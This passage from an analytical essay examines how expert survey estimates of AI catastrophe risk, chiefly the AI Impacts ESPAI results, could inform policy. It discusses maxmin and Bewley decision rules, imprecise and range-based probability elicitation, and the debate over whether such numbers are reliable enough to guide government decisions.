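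The maxmin rule can explain a common response to a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the colours match. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. No single probability justifies this, because if red is less than 50% likely in the second urn, black must be more than 50% likely. But someone who considers every mix possible and applies the rule would value a bet on the first urn at $50 and a bet on the second at $0, since the second urn might contain no balls of the named colour.

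Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Most are standard, such as the condition that an option whose results are at least as good as another's in every situation is at least as good overall. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone who is indifferent between two options find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they applied the rule to a set of priors, and their choices determine the set. Because the proof derives the priors from choices a person already makes, it doesn't show which priors they should adopt or provide a reason to fill the set with survey answers.

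### Four ranges from one survey

For a single event such as a catastrophe, a set of priors is a range of probabilities. There are at least four ways to get such a range from the 2023 wave.

| Source of the range | Range | What its width measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of the different wordings | 5% to 10% | effect of wording |
| Middle half of respondents, general wording | from between 0% and 5% to between 19% and 24% | disagreement |
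| All answers | in effect 0% to 100% | the most extreme respondents |
| Worst-case bounds on the mean, general wording | 2.4% to 87.4% | missing answers |

The limits of the middle half are approximate because Grace and colleagues do not report the quartiles themselves.

The range of medians is narrow, but its width depends on how many question wordings AI Impacts used. The general wording alone would have given a single number, and ten wordings might have given a wider range, even with no difference in the researchers' beliefs. The range is also affected by heaping, the tendency of respondents to answer in round numbers.

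The middle half of the answers shows how much researchers disagree. A larger sample would locate the quartiles more precisely but would not narrow the range between them.

The full range has a worse flaw, because adding respondents can widen it but never narrow it. Each end also depends on one person's answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates by eleven well-known people, gathered second-hand, from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Anyone who applied maxmin with that list as the set of priors would be relying on Yampolskiy's number alone.

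The worst-case bounds would shrink to a single number, the mean, if everyone responded, even if no two respondents agreed.

None of these ranges measures how vague a researcher's own belief is. If everyone AI Impacts contacted had responded and answered 5% to every wording, all four ranges would shrink to exactly 5%. Yet each researcher might have been thinking "somewhere between 1% and 20%" and typed 5% because the form accepts only one number. Conversely, researchers might disagree widely even though each holds an exact opinion.

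### Asking people for a range

One way to find out how vague people's beliefs are is to ask them. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, did this with 1,255 Americans in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of people over 50. Respondents gave the percent chance that they would develop dementia. The interviewer then asked whether that number was exact or had been rounded or approximated. Those who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

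About 49% had a precise probability in mind, and 46.5% gave a range. Half of the ranges were at least 20 points wide, and one in ten was at least 80 points wide. If AI researchers were similar, many of those who answered 5% to an extinction question would have been willing to give a range such as "less than 20 percent".

Giustinelli and colleagues also found that people tended to overstate very small probabilities at first and to give lower ones when the interviewer probed, which suggests that some ESPAI answers of 5% may be too high. A sizeable share of the people who gave a range left their first answer outside it, so an analyst cannot recover the range by adding a margin around that answer. Of those who had first said 0%, 73% called it exact and only 15.5% gave a range. People who had first said 50% were no more likely than others to hold a vague belief, which counts against reading every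 50% in ESPAI as "no idea".

Ranges are probably more relevant to machine-learning researchers' answers about extinction in ESPAI than to older Americans' answers about dementia, because doctors have at least counted how many people develop dementia, while nobody has any record of AI catastrophes. In the dementia study, more educated respondents were less likely to round but more likely to hold a vague belief, so training does not seem to remove the vagueness. In the version published in 2022, Giustinelli and colleagues add that rounding and vagueness about future long-term care became much less common when people were told to suppose they knew whether they would get dementia. Respondents might likewise give firmer answers to ESPAI's outcome question, which tells them to suppose that HLMI will exist, than to the extinction questions.

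Researchers in other fields already ask for ranges. *Capturing richer information*, a paper on range answers in surveys, points out that ranges distinguish people who are unsure from people who are neutral, whereas both may pick the middle of an ordinary scale. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes an exercise on natural resource management in which participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the bounds contained the true value. Of the 101 people who received the questions, 76 answered the first round. Putting bounds on measurable quantities, as they did, is easier than putting bounds on a probability, but the response suggests that experts will do the extra work.

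In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts two follow-up questions: how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur, and how certain they are that it will not. If the two figures total less than 100%, the remainder is ignorance. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when only three sides have been seen, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Someone who ignored the unseen sides would put it at one in three.

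By the same method, two researchers can give the same answer even though their evidence leaves very different amounts of room for catastrophe. Lohn defines the probability as the certainty in favour divided by the total certainty in either direction. A researcher who is 5% certain of catastrophe and 95% certain of safety would answer 5%. So would one who is 1% certain of catastrophe, 19% certain of safety and otherwise ignorant, since 1 / (1 + 19) is 5%. Subtracting the certainty of safety from 100% leaves 5% room for catastrophe for the first researcher and 81% for the second.

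Lohn warns that such figures are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, and that people have less practice giving them. Combining them across experts is also risky. If 100 experts are each 5% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, an analyst who treats them as independent sources gets a combined certainty of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so analysts should not combine their answers this way. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. But the two questions would be useful even if AI Impacts only published the answers side by side.

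### A policy that fails at 5% and passes at 10%

Suppose that a policy would reduce the probability of catastrophe from *p* to 0.9*p* but would itself cause a loss equal to 0.8% of what a catastrophe would destroy. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not describe a real proposal. As a share of what a catastrophe would destroy, the expected loss is *p* without the policy and 0.9*p* + 0.8% with it.

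| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the policy | Expected loss with the policy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% | no policy |
| 8% | 8% | 8% | equal |
| 10% | 10% | 9.8% | policy |

The policy lowers the expected loss only if the risk is above 8%, which is between the two medians. Someone who applies maxmin to the range from 5% to 10% compares the worst case for each option. The largest expected loss is 10% without the policy and 9.8% with it, so they adopt it. Someone whose range goes no higher than 5% rejects it, because their largest expected loss is 5% without the policy and 5.3% with it.

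In 2023, the policy's result depended on the loss-of-control question, the only wording with a median of 10%. If AI Impacts had not asked it, the highest median would have been 5% and the policy would have failed. In the 2024 wave, the general wording also had a median of 10%, so the policy would have passed without the loss-of-control question.

The policy also passes under the other three ranges, because they extend well above 8%. In general, a policy passes under maxmin if its cost is below a tenth of the range's upper end, which is 1% for the range of medians, about 2% for the middle half, 8.7% for the worst-case bounds and 10% for the full range. Under maxmin, then, the less one assumes about the missing answers, the more one should be willing to spend, up to a tenth of everything humanity has. This is a serious weakness of maxmin when the set of priors is very wide, because using it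 with a range from 0% to 100% means acting as if catastrophe were certain.

Deciding by the median has the odd effect of putting the policy to a majority vote of respondents. The policy is worthwhile to anyone whose probability is above 8%. Because answers cluster at round numbers, this group is almost the same as those who answered 10% or more. The policy would have received 47% of the vote among respondents given the general wording and 51% among those given the loss-of-control wording.

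Wording affects the choice less when the answers are averaged than when medians are used. Expected loss is proportional to *p*, so the average of the respondents' expected losses equals the expected loss at their mean answer. The four means for 2023 range from 9% to 19.4%. All are above 8%, so the policy passes under every wording. The margin is small on the outcome question, where the expected loss is 9% without the policy and 8.9% with it, and a modest nonresponse bias would reverse that result. Still, a decision-maker who is willing to give every respondent equal weight can use the mean as a single probability.

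### The upper end and the lower end

Because a catastrophe is the worst result, a maxmin decision depends only on the upper end of the probability range. People who cite the surveys usually stress the lower end, saying that researchers see a risk of "at least" 5%. Hardly anyone cites the surveys for an upper bound, which is what a maxmin decision would require.

A floor does matter under the rule Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, which is to leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior in the set. With a range from 5% to 10%, the example policy fails Bewley's rule because it is worse than the status quo at 5%, though it passes under maxmin. If the policy cost only 0.4%, it would be better at 5% and at every higher probability, so it would pass under both rules. Someone who argues that even a 5% risk justifies action is implicitly using Bewley's rule. The argument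 works for cheap policies, as long as 5% really is a floor.

The survey hardly matters for very cheap policies. If the same policy cost 0.001% of the value at stake, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%, so the decision would be the same whether researchers say 5% or 10%. The survey can change a decision only when the break-even probability falls within the disputed range.

All of this assumes that the policy removes a tenth of the risk. If the set of priors also allows for the policy achieving nothing, the worst expected loss is 10.8% with the policy and 10% without it, so maxmin rejects the policy. Maxmin selects the option with the least bad worst case, so it can reject a cautious AI regulation that might not work. ESPAI did not ask how much any particular policy would reduce the risk.

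### Does the median view put the risk at "at least 5%"?

AI Impacts reports the 5% as a lower limit on the median view. In its *FAQ*, Grace infers this from the answers about the next hundred years and, in a footnote, from those about loss of control. Both risks are included in the total risk, from any cause at any time, so neither can exceed it.

If researchers' beliefs are consistent, their median probability of catastrophe in the next hundred years is a lower bound on their median for all time. Each researcher's all-time probability must be at least as high as their hundred-year probability. So if at least half of the researchers put the hundred-year probability at 5% or more, the same people put the all-time probability at 5% or more, and the all-time median is at least 5%. Because AI Impacts assigned the question wordings at random, the people who answered the hundred-year question can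 represent all respondents, apart from sampling error.

The loss-of-control wording can be used to test the inference. Its median answer was 10%, which would imply a median of at least 10% for AI advances of any kind, but that median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the higher loss-of-control answers, so respondents as a group probably broke the rule the inference depends on.

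If the inference holds, the median view is therefore at least 10%, which is a stronger conclusion than Grace draws. But if mentioning loss of control inflated the answers, mentioning a hundred years may have changed them too. The inference derives one belief from another, but the survey recorded only answers, which depend partly on the question's wording.

The footnote's conclusion that "the whole group" puts the chance at 5% or more is also too strong. A median shows only that at least half of a group gave that answer or a higher one. In 2023, 42% of respondents to the outcome question put the chance of an extremely bad result below 5%.

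The general wording gives a median of 5% without the inference, but a sceptic could just as accurately report that the median respondent puts the risk at 5% at most. A mild nonresponse bias would be enough to bring the median below 5%, so neither version sets a limit on the median view of all the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

### From what researchers believe to how large the risk is

Even if the surveys had proved that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, this would not show that a decision-maker should use a probability of at least 5% without the further premise that researchers do not typically overestimate the risk. "Overestimate" here means giving a higher probability than all the available evidence supports, since the catastrophe will either happen or not. Using the answers as an upper limit would require the premise that researchers do not typically underestimate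 the risk.

The spread of the answers shows that many individual researchers must be far from that figure. Whatever the right figure is, the respondents' errors obey the equation

average squared error of respondents = squared error of their mean + variance of their answers

Answers to the general wording had a standard deviation of 23 points, so their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least 23 points. It is 23 points if the evidence supports 16.2%, the mean answer, and about 28 points if the evidence supports 1%, because the mean is then about 15 points too high. As Grace acknowledges, such varied predictions must be fairly inaccurate individually, but we can't judge from this whether the group's average is accurate.

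An average is accurate when individual errors cancel out, but they won't if everyone errs in the same direction. AI researchers may well lean towards seeing their field as powerful, since believing that AI can change the world is one reason to enter it. They may also know too little about politics and institutions, which Grace and colleagues mention as a limit on the researchers' expertise. This lack of knowledge could make them too worried or not worried enough.

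The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of only 0.38%. Their question was narrower than ESPAI's general wording, so they could consistently have given a higher figure if asked ESPAI's question. Still, a reader who trusts them more than AI researchers is unlikely to accept 5% as a lower bound.

The answers can still be evidence about the probability of catastrophe without being a bound on it. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a 90% chance that the danger is negligible. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then 2%. If they judge that answers like ESPAI's would be twice as likely if AI were seriously dangerous, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to about 18% and the overall probability to 3.6%. If they think such answers would be equally likely either way, it stays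 at 2%. The survey's effect on their estimate depends on how closely they think researchers' worries follow the real danger, and the survey provides little evidence about that.

### Should governments use such numbers at all?

Grace defends the use of rough guesses because, she argues, governments cannot avoid guessing. When they decide to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. Without a trustworthy model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. But she does not recommend acting on the exact figures, and thinks a more thorough analysis of the problem would often be a better response.

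The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past cases, but none are close enough to extinction through AI. The second is to use a theory of how the event comes about, as scientists do when they work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from that of small ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which other people have reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

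Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no one could tell from forecasters' records who is good at judging very small risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. The second exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold, but this affects only one forecast in a hundred and lowers the forecaster's score very little each time. They calculate that telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, two common scoring rules.

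This objection is powerful against using past performance to choose between 1% and one in a million, but weaker against the figures in ESPAI. By the same formula, a forecaster who never went below 10% would stand out on the logarithmic score after roughly ten thousand forecasts. That is still more than most people ever make, but a large forecasting platform might collect enough from a group. The more basic difficulty remains that skill at forecasting elections or benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

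Narayanan and Kapoor's case is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly would certainly burden some people and companies because of a speculative risk. Surveys do badly by this standard because they report a number, such as 5%, without the reasoning behind it, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore them. They accept that the organizers of the 2022 tournament published the forecasters' arguments, but they found those arguments no better than ordinary speculation.

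Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This is Bewley's rule with a set of priors that extends almost to zero. The example policy would always fail this test, because it costs 0.8% and prevents almost nothing when the risk is close to 0%. One reader of the essay asked why policies should not also have to do well if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate it.

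Narayanan and Kapoor could answer with their argument that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. But this is a principle about fairness and does not show that the risk is low. It also leaves out the people an AI catastrophe would harm, who have not agreed to the danger either.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful to policymakers and complement tools such as scenario planning. They also make it possible to see over time whose predictions about AI progress come true. That is a good reason to ask researchers when AI will reach particular milestones, as most of ESPAI does, and Narayanan and Kapoor also consider such questions worthwhile. It is a weaker reason to ask about extinction, since nobody would be left to check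 the forecast.

Grace does not want governments to put 5% into a formula, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to using estimates only to signal that some experts consider the risk significant. They disagree only about whether the ESPAI answers should count for anything beyond that when a policy is costly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a middle course for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack without first agreeing on its probability, because the event is plausible and the consequences would be severe. They could likewise use forecasts about AI to decide which situations need a plan. For this purpose, it is enough that a substantial minority of researchers take catastrophe seriously, which is also the ESPAI result least vulnerable to nonresponse. But when a precaution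 is expensive, governments still have to ask whether the risk is nearer 5% or 10%.

The same review suggests asking for forecasts conditional on what governments do. A decision-maker cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given action would change that chance. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with an asteroid on course for Earth. Forecasters who expect a space agency to deflect it will put the chance of disaster near zero, but their forecast is no reason to cancel the mission. Likewise, a researcher may have answered 5% in ESPAI because they expect strict regulation, and might have answered 30% if they expected none.

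AI Impacts could ask one random group for the probability of catastrophe if governments adopt a particular policy and another group for the probability if they do not. With about 1,300 answers in each group and a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the difference in means would be about 0.9 points. The survey would clearly detect a difference if researchers expected the policy to lower the risk from 16% to 12%, but might not if they expected it to lower the risk only to 14.4%.
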